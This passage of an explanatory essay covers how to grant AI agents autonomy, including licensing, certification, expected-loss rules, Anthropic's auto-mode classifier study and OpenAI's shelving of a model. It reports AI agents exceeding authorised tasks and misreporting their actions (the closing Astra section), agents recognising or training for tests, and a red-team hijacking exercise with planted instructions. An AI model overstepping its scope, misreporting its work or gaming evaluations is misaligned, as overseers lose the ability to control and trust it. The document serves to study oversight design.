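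This is a good argument, and the main reason to grant permission in stages even if the evidence from each stage is weak. It works only if the limit holds. Agents sometimes ignore written instructions, so the payment system has to enforce the limit. The limit has to cover the total across all copies of an agent as well as each payment, because a thousand copies could each make small mistakes that add up to a large one.

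The step must also last long enough for mistakes to surface. If customers take six weeks to complain about a wrongly refused refund, four weeks without complaints are weak evidence that the agent is refusing correctly, and the retailer should wait longer or check a sample of the refusals itself. Utah faces a longer delay, because a patient may take a renewed drug for 90 days before anyone sees its effect. Reviewers who approve the agent's decisions out of habit would weaken the safeguard further.

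Some permissions can't be granted in small steps. The retailer can withdraw a payment limit, and can sometimes recover a payment, but it can't take back a customer's address that the agent has posted online. An agent allowed to change the bank account for all refunds could do the maximum damage with its first action. Patil and colleagues order their levels of delegation by the consequence of an undetected error. Under the same approach, a clerk would have to approve such actions however good the agent's record is.

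Time is the other constraint. If each of the 13 steps to a $500 limit took a month, the trial would last more than a year, and the developer might replace the model several times before it ended. Restarting after every update would be safest, but the agent might never get past the first few steps. The retailer could instead have the new version draft refunds for the same tickets as the old one for a few weeks, then move the new version back a step or two for the activities in which they differ.

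## Licences and certificates for AI agents

The retailer's staged trial could take more than a year, and a shop with two clerks can hardly run one. Either could instead rely on an outside body that has already assessed the agent, much as patients rely on a medical board to assess their surgeon. A *licence* is a permission that the law requires for certain work, whereas buyers are free to ignore a certificate. Most licensing and certification schemes for AI agents are still proposals, and the most detailed licensing plans come from medicine.

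### What a credential adds to a test

A test produces a score, and the buyer has to decide what to do with it. With a credential, a third-party certifier makes that decision under its own name. The certifier also limits what the holder may do and can later withdraw its approval, which is especially useful when tests are weak because it lets the certifier correct its mistakes.

A licensing body can also learn more than any single buyer. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one refund in 10,000. A retailer with 1,000 refunds a month would see one about every ten months and might dismiss it as bad luck. A body that collects reports from 50 such retailers would see about five a month. This works only if the retailers report their incidents and run the same agent with the same tools and instructions.

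### Why the credential must cost unsuitable candidates more

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains how a credential can be informative even if earning it teaches nothing. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount of schooling *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with that much schooling and 1 to everyone else.

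The more productive workers gain from schooling if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1, so if *y* is below 2. The less productive ones are better off without it if 2 − *y* is less than 1, so if *y* is above 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly. The general condition is:

cost to suitable candidates < benefit of the credential < cost to unsuitable candidates

A medical knowledge exam can meet this condition, because a developer with a weak model would have to spend heavily to make it pass. Suppose instead that the licence depends on an honesty test and is worth $5 million, and that one developer has an honest agent while another's cheats when nobody is checking. If each can train its agent to pass for $100,000, both will do so, and the licence won't help buyers tell them apart. Each doctor also has to pass in person, whereas a developer pays for the training once and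 can use the result in every copy of its agent.

The condition could still hold if the cost came later, as a penalty. Suppose each developer pledges a sum *F*, which it loses if its agent causes a serious incident, and the chance of one is 5% for the honest agent and 50% for the other. Only the developer of the honest agent would gain by applying if:

0.05 × *F* < $5 million < 0.5 × *F*

The pledge would have to be between $10 million and $100 million. This assumes that somebody detects the incident and that developers know which kind of agent they have. Spence's workers knew their own costs, but a developer may wrongly believe that its agent is honest, in which case pledging the money would show only the developer's confidence.

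### Two proposals to license clinical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues that device clearance suits generative AI poorly because one model can work in many areas of medicine. It proposes licensing such systems much as states license clinicians.

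Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises the plan. An AI system would take an exam for each competence and then complete a supervised pilot, like a doctor's residency, at an accredited health system. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow and could switch the system off. The system would take updated tests every year. A licensing board would handle complaints and could put the system on probation, require a fix, or suspend or revoke the licence.

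According to *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025), the licence would cover the developer's base model. It would not cover the tools and instructions around the model, so the hospital would be mainly responsible for checking those.

In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a related plan in the medical journal *JAMA* for AI that treats patients without a clinician checking each case. Bergman explained it in an interview with Penn LDI, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors.

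The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. This is stricter than the rule for people, most of whom pass even if they score below the median. But leading AI models can easily meet it. According to the website Science-Based Medicine, many of them soon outscored physicians on multiple-choice medical exams. The exam would therefore keep out weak systems but would not help a clinic choose among the strong ones.

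Next, the AI would work in the clinic while supervising clinicians reviewed its cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. The value of this step depends on how many patients are required and how well the AI must perform. Utah's prescription pilot set numbers of patients but no required level of performance.

The AI would then receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but leave prescribing to a clinician. If a case looked serious or fell outside its scope, the AI would hand it over to a human.

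The licence would last one or two years, and monitoring would continue throughout. Bergman also wants every health system to test the AI on its own patients, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. The vendor had reported good results, but a 2021 study at the University of Michigan found that the system missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

Bergman argues that AI that only assists clinicians can't make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because the supply of clinicians limits how much it can do. Emanuel goes further in an interview reported in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026). He expects human review to make results worse as models become more accurate. If he is right, keeping a clinician in charge would eventually harm patients. But this is a forecast, and a regulator would need evidence for each task before acting on it.

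Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called Bressman's plan a clever thought experiment in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with it. They doubted that a licensing board could simply replace a central regulator, since somebody would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before it was used with patients. They also questioned whether boards could acquire enough expertise in AI. The federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight that Bergman and his co-authors propose would address both points. Developers' fees would fund the office, but Congress would first have to create it.

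### A model bill with a faster route

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislators that would license companies operating clinical AI as a new type of healthcare provider. Class A licences are for services that the state regulates as medical practice, Class B for software with FDA clearance, and Class C for therapy, coaching or monitoring that involves no diagnosis. Each licence also has a modifier for autonomy.

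| Modifier | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| L0 | Lower-risk work that needs no licence, for companies that want one anyway, for instance to bill for the service |
| L1 | Advise on critical or urgent conditions |
| L2 | Diagnose, treat or prescribe under a clinician who can intervene |
| L3 | Do the same without a clinician supervising each case |

New licences are provisional for two years unless the state agrees to shorten the period. During that time, the state can limit the number of patients or require physicians to review cases. A company gets a full licence if its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably careful human clinician.

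Several provisions weaken these controls. The state has 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if an ethics review is needed. If it misses the deadline, the applicant automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days, based only on its own sworn statement that it meets the requirements.

Limits on patient numbers don't apply to consenting patients who have several chronic illnesses, live in an area short of doctors or can't see a clinician soon enough, if a physician confirms it. A cautious trial would leave some of these patients until last.

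New general restrictions, including tougher benchmarks, need six votes on a nine-member board, so any four members can block them. The state must also show that each restriction is the least burdensome way to deal with a documented risk. It can still discipline an individual company without a board vote.

The financial penalties are also small compared with the value of a licence. The minimum bond is $50,000, so the developer of the dishonest agent in the earlier example would expect to lose $25,000 for a licence worth $5 million. The bill also requires malpractice insurance, but this penalises a risky agent only if insurers can identify it and charge more to cover it. A cap on damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period reduces the penalty further, although the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence.

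The table compares the three plans.

| | Bressman's plan | Bergman's plan | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ideally a federal digital board | A new federal office | A state licensing director |
| Before full approval | Exams and a supervised pilot | Human medical exams and supervised deployment | Benchmarks, insurance, a bond and usually two provisional years |
| Limits | Functions, patients and autonomy | Tasks in a particular setting | Licence class and autonomy modifier |
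| Rechecks | Yearly retest | Renewal every one or two years | Yearly performance report |
| Responsibility for harm | Clinician and institution at first, developer as autonomy grows | Much of it with the institution that uses the AI | The licensed company, with a partial cap at first |

The bill openly serves companies and their backers. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* recommends an earlier version to innovators and investors, citing benefits such as billing, limited liability and protection from "turf wars". The bill also protects patients by banning advertising during care, requiring companies to tell patients when an AI is treating them, and giving patients of supervised AI a right to human review. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted the same bill as the *Clinical AI Services Act*. It was a member's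 draft and had not become official ALEC policy when it was posted.

The academic proposals put more weight on evidence before approval, but they aren't free of interests either. Large academic health systems would be well placed to host the supervised pilots, and several of the proposals' authors work at universities that run such systems. A single federal licence would also suit developers. GRIP, a compliance news service, reports that AI health companies are lobbying for one to avoid different rules in every state.

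### Certificates for agents in other jobs

The refund agent's developer could apply for an *autonomy certificate*. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes this as a certificate stating the highest of the essay's five levels at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an *autonomy case*, an argument with evidence that the agent acts at that level and no higher. A government institute, a charity or a company would run private tests before issuing the certificate.

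The essay also suggests a way to find an agent's level. Testers run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, they run the tasks again with a user who can give approvals, then with one who also offers advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate.

This procedure can mistake low skill for low autonomy. A clumsy refund agent that never asks anyone before paying would fail the unaided round and get a lower level, even though it acts alone as readily as a skilled one. Understating the level is the dangerous error when a certificate sets an upper limit. Testers could avoid it by also counting how often the agent takes consequential actions without approval. Even an accurate certificate would cover only how the agent involves its user, not whether it makes good decisions for the retailer.

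A scheme for businesses would test more of the agent's conduct. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" for agents in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. The process starts with a description of what the agent may do, in which fields, under which rules and with how much autonomy. Software then generates test scenarios, and an AI model judges the agent's answers. Some scenarios cover legal requirements, some cover routine business calculations, and in others a person tries to trick the agent into breaking its limits.

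An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios gets approval. If it passes between 80% and 95%, a person has to review it before use, and if it passes fewer than 80%, the system blocks it. The certificate expires after a set time, and any change to the code, the model or the rulebook cancels it.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal describe a case at a Vietnamese bank that shows the appeal of such tests. An agent that screened new customers handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation traced the fault to a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

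Their controlled pilot was less encouraging. The certificate is supposed to require tests that cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but the generated scenarios covered 48.3% of a 125-item checklist. That was more than the 33.1% from a method based on invented users, but not significantly more than the roughly 41% from telling a model the agent's role and industry, and the scenarios were no better at exposing planted faults. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark. Luong Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and the rulebook and the checklist had the same author, which the paper acknowledges.

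The pass mark counts all failures equally. One example rule is that a bank's agent must never tell a customer that the bank has reported them for suspicious activity. An agent could break this rule in one of 30 scenarios and still be approved. Short tests are also unreliable. Each of the pilot's test suites has 30 scenarios, and at that length an agent that fails 10% of the time has about an 18% chance of approval. The thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has yet compared them with the rate of incidents in real use.

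### Exams and penalties made for people

A medical exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs. It works as a proxy because people who pass tend to have much of the rest too. They have spent years around patients, can usually see when one is getting worse, and normally care whether their patients live. A model can pass without any of this. Studies that link exam scores to later performance followed people, so a regulator can't use them to judge how well the same scores predict a model's performance.

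Rittenberg and her colleagues reply in part that generative models make some mistakes that resemble human ones, including gaps in knowledge and lapses in judgement, and that clinical licensing already allows for these by varying supervision from task to task. Neither clinical proposal relies on exams alone. The exam can be a cheap first screen, provided that the licensing decision depends mostly on supervised work. But this makes licensing slower and more expensive than a comparison with exam scores suggests.

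Professional discipline is harder to carry over to AI agents. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that organisations can trust staff with broad permissions partly because staff have professional duties, careers and reputations to protect. A doctor may check a dose twice because a mistake could end her career, but there is no good reason to expect the threat of suspension to make an agent more careful, since it has no career to lose.

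But developers and hospitals do respond to penalties, and Bressman's plan would hold them liable. Suspension also protects patients even if it deters no one, because a suspended agent can't treat them. In this respect licensing works better for software than for people, since suspending an agent can stop every copy on the same day, whereas removing a bad doctor protects only that doctor's patients.

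The disadvantage is that hundreds of clinics may depend on those copies, so a regulator may hesitate to act. The Cicero bill partly addresses this by requiring each company to plan for the loss of its licence, including the transfer of patient data within 72 hours, but clinics would still need someone to see their patients.

### Integrity and the paid certifier

The exams in both clinical proposals test competence, but a competent agent can still misreport what it did. Adding an honesty exam wouldn't solve this, since the agent might recognise it or train for it. A defender of licensing can reply that a licence doesn't have to certify integrity if it limits the agent's permissions and someone monitors how the agent uses them.

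The Cicero bill, for example, would let the state monitor how often a company's AI refers patients to businesses that the company owns, and compare that rate with the regional average. If the AI sent 60% of patients to an affiliated pharmacy and the average was 20%, the state would presume that the AI was steering patients for profit, and the company would have to show otherwise. The AI has to behave acceptably in its real work to pass this audit, so recognising a test doesn't help it.

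But the company can easily rebut the presumption, because the bill accepts the greater convenience of using businesses under common ownership as a good reason. The company would prove its case with stored copies of the AI's decision logic, which it must keep for two years. The bill exempts components that the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, but one of those components may have made the referral.

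A certifier may also be lenient with applicants who pay its fees. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

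The proposals for AI differ in how well they guard against this. Under Bergman's plan, developers would pay fees but couldn't shop around, because there would be only one federal office. The autonomy certificates could come from competing companies, which would have a reason to be lenient. Under the Cicero bill, a developer could start in the state where approval was easiest, because other states with similar rules must generally accept that state's full licence without a new provisional period. A state may refuse if it establishes that the other state's rules protect patients materially less.

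The Gujarat approach would be easy to copy for certificates. Developers could pay into a common fund, which would assign each agent to a certifier at random and pay a second certifier to repeat some of the tests.

### Renewal, retesting and suspension

A doctor's licence can last for years because doctors change slowly, but an agent can change overnight when its developer replaces the model. An annual retest, as in Bressman's plan, could leave a new version in use for months based on the old version's results.

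The strictest solution is to cancel the credential after any change, as Luong Tuan and Sanyal propose. But if a developer updates its model every three months and a full review takes 90 days, each version will get its certificate about when the next one replaces it. Developers might also put off useful security fixes to avoid losing their certificates.

The Knight Institute essay proposes a faster review for minor updates. Similarly, the FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get advance approval for specified changes and for how they will test them. However, it is hard to know in advance which updates are minor. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat a short set of tests after every update and conduct a full review if the results change.

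Expiry dates are useful even when the agent stays the same, because new drugs come into use, fraudsters find new methods, and test questions leak.

A regulator has to notice a problem before it can suspend a licence. The Cicero bill lets the state suspend a licence if data show "model drift" or worse safety results. Suppose an agent's rate of serious errors doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Over 10,000 cases, the expected number of errors rises from 10 to 20, and a regulator would probably notice. Over 1,000 cases, there is about a 41% chance of at most one error, so the yearly report could easily look normal. Small operators therefore need to pool their data or report each serious incident immediately. The bill requires companies to report serious harm and significant near misses as well as yearly results.

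A serious incident can justify suspending an agent before anyone knows the cause. Waiting for proof would leave every copy of the agent running, while a short suspension causes some inconvenience and a backlog. The retailer could go back to having a clerk approve each of the refund agent's payments until it had found the fault.

### Rechecking doctors and clearance holders

The evidence that periodic rechecks improve doctors' work is weak. The American Board of Internal Medicine used to issue certificates for life, but doctors certified from 1990 had to renew theirs every ten years. In 2014 Bradley Gray and colleagues, some of whom worked for the board, compared doctors certified just before and just after the change. The two groups' patients had similar trends in avoidable hospital admissions. Costs grew slightly less for patients of the doctors who had to renew, by about 2.5% of the average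 cost. Another 2014 study, by John Hayes and colleagues, looked at doctors treating military veterans and found no significant difference on ten measures of care.

British doctors have had to *revalidate* every five years since the end of 2012, mainly through yearly appraisals and feedback from patients and colleagues. A 2019 study by Nils Gutacker and colleagues found that revalidation led more hospital doctors in England to stop practising. Some of those who stopped may have been poor doctors, but others may have retired early to avoid the paperwork.

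Rules may also have little effect if nobody enforces them. The Health Care Blog (2023) argues that American medical boards seldom discipline doctors who perform poorly, and that continuing education requirements are too low to keep doctors up to date. This is an opinion piece, but it gives a fair reason not to assume that every part of medical licensing works and is worth copying for AI agents.

Security agencies have moved from periodic to continuous checks. The United States used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearance about every five years and those with Secret clearance about every ten. Under *continuous vetting*, computers check criminal, financial and other records for new entries, and investigators follow up the alerts. If problems arise evenly over time, a check every ten years finds them five years late on average, while an automated check can find them within days. As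 expected, the agency in charge has reported finding problems years earlier than under the old schedule. There is little public evidence on whether discovering debts and arrests earlier reduces leaks.

Continuous vetting can also miss conduct that never enters the records. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who had posted classified documents online. Colleagues had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of them had deliberately failed to report all they knew.

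An agent is easier to vet in this way because its logs can record almost everything it does at work. The retailer can compare every refund with the order behind it, so it doesn't need an equivalent of a credit check. These daily comparisons are more useful here than annual renewal because they test the agent's conduct directly.

### Permission that depends on current evidence

Shajari's proposal extends this idea from monitoring an agent to adjusting its permissions automatically. The agent's owner sets a limit on what the agent may ever do. Software keeps a list of the evidence in the agent's favour, such as test results, and checks that each item is still valid and applies to present conditions. Evidence that passes both checks supports specific claims about the agent, and the owner's policy converts those claims into permissions. The permissions can shrink or grow but never exceed the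 owner's limit.

The distinction between valid and applicable evidence matters because an agent can become riskier without changing. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that performed well in tests under normal market conditions. If the market suddenly becomes turbulent, the test results are still valid, but they no longer show that the agent can trade safely. The software might then reduce the agent's trading limit, require a person to approve each trade, or let the agent only recommend trades. When the market calms down, the software could restore the earlier permissions.

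The software also has to block actions that it approved before conditions changed. It gives each new set of permissions a number. Suppose the agent places an order under set 41, and while the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit and a new set, 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the software rejects it as out of date, and the agent has to apply again.

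In Shajari's tests with a simulated broker, a prototype reduced and restored permissions as intended and blocked outdated orders. The tests show that the software follows its rules in one setting, but not that those rules lead to good decisions or prevent harm, and Shajari doesn't claim that they do.

The approach also depends on someone listing the right conditions in advance. If the retailer tested its agent only on English tickets but never recorded this as a condition, the agent would keep the same permissions even if many Spanish tickets arrived. And if the agent recognised that it was being tested, the evidence from that test would count as valid until somebody found out.

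The retailer could use a simple version without special software. For each permission, it would record the evidence that supports it, the version of the agent that produced that evidence, and the conditions at the time, such as a working link to the courier's data. If that link fails on a Saturday night, the payment system would hold refunds for late parcels until the link works again or a clerk can check them.

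## Setting the bar and making the decision

The retailer now has test results, several months of checked drafts and perhaps a certificate. It still has to decide how strong this evidence must be before the agent pays refunds on its own. The answer depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on the agent.

### When less supervision is worth the risk

A simple rule compares the gain and the risk for a single refund. The retailer should widen the agent's permission if:

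*V* > *q* × *C*

*V* is what the retailer gains by not having a clerk check the refund, and *C* is the cost of a failure. The added probability of a failure, *q*, is the chance that one gets through without the clerk minus the chance that one gets through with the clerk. Nobody knows *q* exactly, so the retailer uses the upper bound supported by its evidence rather than its best guess.

Suppose each check costs $1 in wages and delay, and the agent has made no serious mistake in 250 trials, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1.2%. Assume for now that the clerk would catch every mistake, so removing the clerk adds the full 1.2%. Assume also that a wrong refund costs the full limit.

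| Permission | Cost of a failure | Upper bound × cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $30 | $30 | $0.36 | Widen |
| Refunds up to $500 | $500 | $5.96 | Keep the clerk |
| Refunds up to $500, held for two days | $50 | $0.60 | Widen |
| Changing the bank account for a customer's refunds | $5,000 | $59.56 | Keep the clerk |

The second and third rows show the same agent with the same record, but in the third, the retailer holds each payment for two days while software compares it with the order. This lets the retailer cancel nine out of ten wrong payments before the money leaves. Such a delay can do more to justify a spending limit than months of further testing. Without the hold, the retailer would need about 1,500 clean trials to justify a $500 limit.

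The last row assumes that the agent has also had 250 clean trials at changing bank accounts, since a good record on refunds is weak evidence of how it will handle a different activity. Even so, the retailer would need about 15,000 clean trials to justify removing the clerk, because it can't recover the money once a fraudster has it.

The upper bound matters most when the record is clean. The observed failure rate is then zero, which makes the expected loss zero for a refund of any size, so a retailer that relied on the observed rate would grant a $50,000 limit after ten good tickets. A more sensible estimate treats every failure rate as equally likely before the trials, which gives an average of 1 ÷ 252, or 0.4%, after 250 clean trials. The rule would then allow refunds of up to $252, compared with $84 under the upper bound.

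A retailer that only wanted the highest average profit would use the 0.4%. The argument for using the upper bound instead is that keeping the clerk too long costs $1 a refund and produces more evidence, while removing the clerk too early exposes every refund, across every copy of the agent, to the same underestimated failure rate. But the retailer shouldn't add caution at every step. The example already assumes a perfect clerk and the largest possible loss, and almost nothing would pass the rule if the retailer also doubled the costs "to be safe".

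### Adding scores up or setting hurdles

The rule needs a failure rate for each kind of failure, but a retailer usually has scores on several qualities and more than one candidate. It could combine the scores in a *weighted sum*:

total = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

Each *x* is a score, and each *w* is the importance the retailer gives it. The retailer could instead set a separate *hurdle* for each quality and reject any agent that misses one. The two methods can lead to different choices. In this invented example, capability counts for half of the total and the other two scores for a quarter each.

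| | Capability | Staying in scope | Truthful reports | Weighted sum | Hurdle of 80 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 90 | 60 | 85 | Fails |
| Agent B | 80 | 85 | 85 | 82.5 | Passes |

Agent A wins on the weighted sum because its skill makes up for its false reports. In the job, skill doesn't make up for them, because the retailer relies on the reports to discover everything else that went wrong, and a skilled agent's false reports may be harder to spot. A sum is reasonable for qualities such as skill at reading photographs and willingness to ask for help, since an agent that reads photographs poorly but asks the clerk about the blurred ones may do as well as one that reads them all.

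Hurdles can also exclude suitable agents by chance, because every score contains some error. If an agent has a 90% chance of clearing each hurdle and the chances are independent, it clears three hurdles 73% of the time and six only 53% of the time. A hurdle also treats a miss by one point the same as a miss by 40. Hurdles are therefore best kept for the few qualities where nothing else can compensate for a failure, and the agents that clear them can then be ranked by a weighted sum.

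The expected-loss rule can set the threshold for a hurdle. If an action outside the agent's scope costs $200 on average and each check still costs $1, the upper bound on the rate of such actions has to be below 0.5%. Establishing that bound takes about 600 trials with no such action.

### Formulas, judgement and the veto

Formulas have predicted job performance better than the *holistic* approach many managers prefer, which is to look at all the evidence and form an overall impression. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues pooled 17 studies of hiring and university admissions that compared the two methods using the same information about the same candidates. The formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, and the experts' had a correlation of 0.28. For two candidates chosen at random, this means the formula picks the better one about 65% of the time and the expert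 about 59%. The experts did worse even when they knew the job and the organisation well.

Inconsistency probably explains much of the gap. An expert may give an interview a lot of weight on Monday and discount a similar one on Friday, while a formula weighs both the same. Experts also react to vivid details, as when the examiners changed a trainee's score after hearing an anecdote.

The retailer can't copy these formulas directly, because researchers usually estimate the weights from hundreds of people and the retailer has only five agents. But it may not need estimated weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas with equal weights often predicted better than experts did. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing sensible measures and treating every candidate alike. The retailer can do the latter by writing down its weights and hurdles before it sees any scores.

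A formula still can't account for facts that nobody put into it. Paul Meehl, who helped develop construct validity, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, the refund agent's developer might call to say that the latest update sometimes loses the order number.

People too often think they have found an exception that justifies overruling a test. In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that gave managers test-based recommendations about applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who overruled the test more often than others hired people who left sooner. If those managers had mostly been acting on good information that the test lacked, their exceptions should have improved their hires.

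A reasonable compromise is to let a person refuse or postpone a permission that the formula would grant, but not grant one that it would refuse. The hiring studies didn't test this arrangement, so the case for it rests on the harm each mistake could do. A mistaken veto keeps a clerk employed for a few more weeks, while a mistaken exception could let a bad agent handle every ticket. The person should write down the reason for each veto, so that the retailer can later check whether the vetoes were any better than chance.

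### Anthropic stops asking users to approve each action

The *q* in the rule depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. A clerk who approves every draft catches nothing, so removing that clerk adds no risk. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming tool, which asked users to approve commands one at a time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the company's decision to stop asking users for approval by default. Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have run in *auto mode*, in which an AI model called a *classifier* checks the agent's actions and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. In October the company announced that auto mode would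 also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they were careless, since most commands are safe. They rejected 39% of the plans the tool proposed, so they were willing to say no when the question seemed worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, so for many people the alternative to auto mode was no review.

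To compare the two kinds of supervision directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a special test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

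| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

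The experiment measures how many dangerous actions each supervisor stops, which is only one of the things someone choosing an agent needs to know. It doesn't measure the agent's integrity. The agent never proposed the dangerous commands, so the results would have been the same whether or not it was honest.

When deciding whether to switch to auto mode, the most important comparison may be between the old supervisor and the new one. If the old supervisor stops 13.6% of dangerous actions and the new one stops 89%, the switch reduces the risk whatever the agent's failure rate is. Agents in auto mode work for longer without interruption, which gives them more opportunities to do harm, but they would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions to cancel the benefit. The argument doesn't hold for a user who reads every prompt carefully and would have stopped nearly all the dangerous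 actions.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Testers who are not working on their own projects have little to lose from a bad command, so they may pay less attention than a programmer whose database is at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used a model to grade how much harm each session involved and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the paid testers, these users were doing real work. But they had chosen their own mode, so the kind of work may have differed between modes. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

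Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all of these tests, but some of the test material was kept from it. Apollo Research tested the improved classifier on a set of artificial cases that Anthropic never saw, and across all of Apollo's cases the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence that auto mode helps, because such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time even without it. The 720 attempts were also 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they provide less evidence than 720 independent trials would.

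A smaller test is more relevant to judgement. In an earlier account of how it built the classifier, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The 89% came from clearly dangerous commands, so it may overstate how well the classifier handles cases like this.

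The classifier does have one useful protection against a persuasive agent, because it sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. A retailer could give its clerks similar protection by showing them the order and the proposed payment before they read the agent's argument for it.

### What the same comparison means for refunds

The retailer can compare supervisors in the same way. The next table adds the cost of checking one refund to the upper bound on the loss from mistakes that get through, again after 250 clean trials. The two detection rates come from Anthropic's experiment, though nobody has shown that they apply to refunds. Three other figures are assumptions: a careful clerk stops 95% of mistakes, any clerk costs $1 per refund, and an automated check costs $0.05.

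| Who checks | $30 at risk | $500 at risk | $5,000 at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0.36 | $5.96 | $59.56 |
| A clerk who approves by habit (stops 13.6%) | $1.31 | $6.15 | $52.47 |
| An automated check (stops 89%) | $0.09 | $0.71 | $6.61 |
| A careful clerk (stops 95%) | $1.02 | $1.30 | $3.98 |

At $500, the clerk who approves by habit is worse than no clerk, because the wages exceed the losses prevented. The automated check is the cheapest choice for small and medium refunds, and the careful clerk is worth paying for when $5,000 is at risk. Anthropic likewise still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

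The retailer probably doesn't know which kind of clerk it has. It could find out by adding 100 drafts with known mistakes to the queue over a month and counting how many the clerk stops. If the clerk stops 15, the retailer may need to send the clerk fewer drafts. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention to occasional, larger decisions, although users may reject plans over taste as well as safety.

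### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the month after auto mode changed who checks the agent, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of how the model itself behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and, in some tests, failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

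Digital Trends reports that the model had become better at avoiding another problem, stopping before a task is finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". The same persistence may have made it worse at staying in scope, since an agent that keeps trying is more likely to use a tool it wasn't given. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

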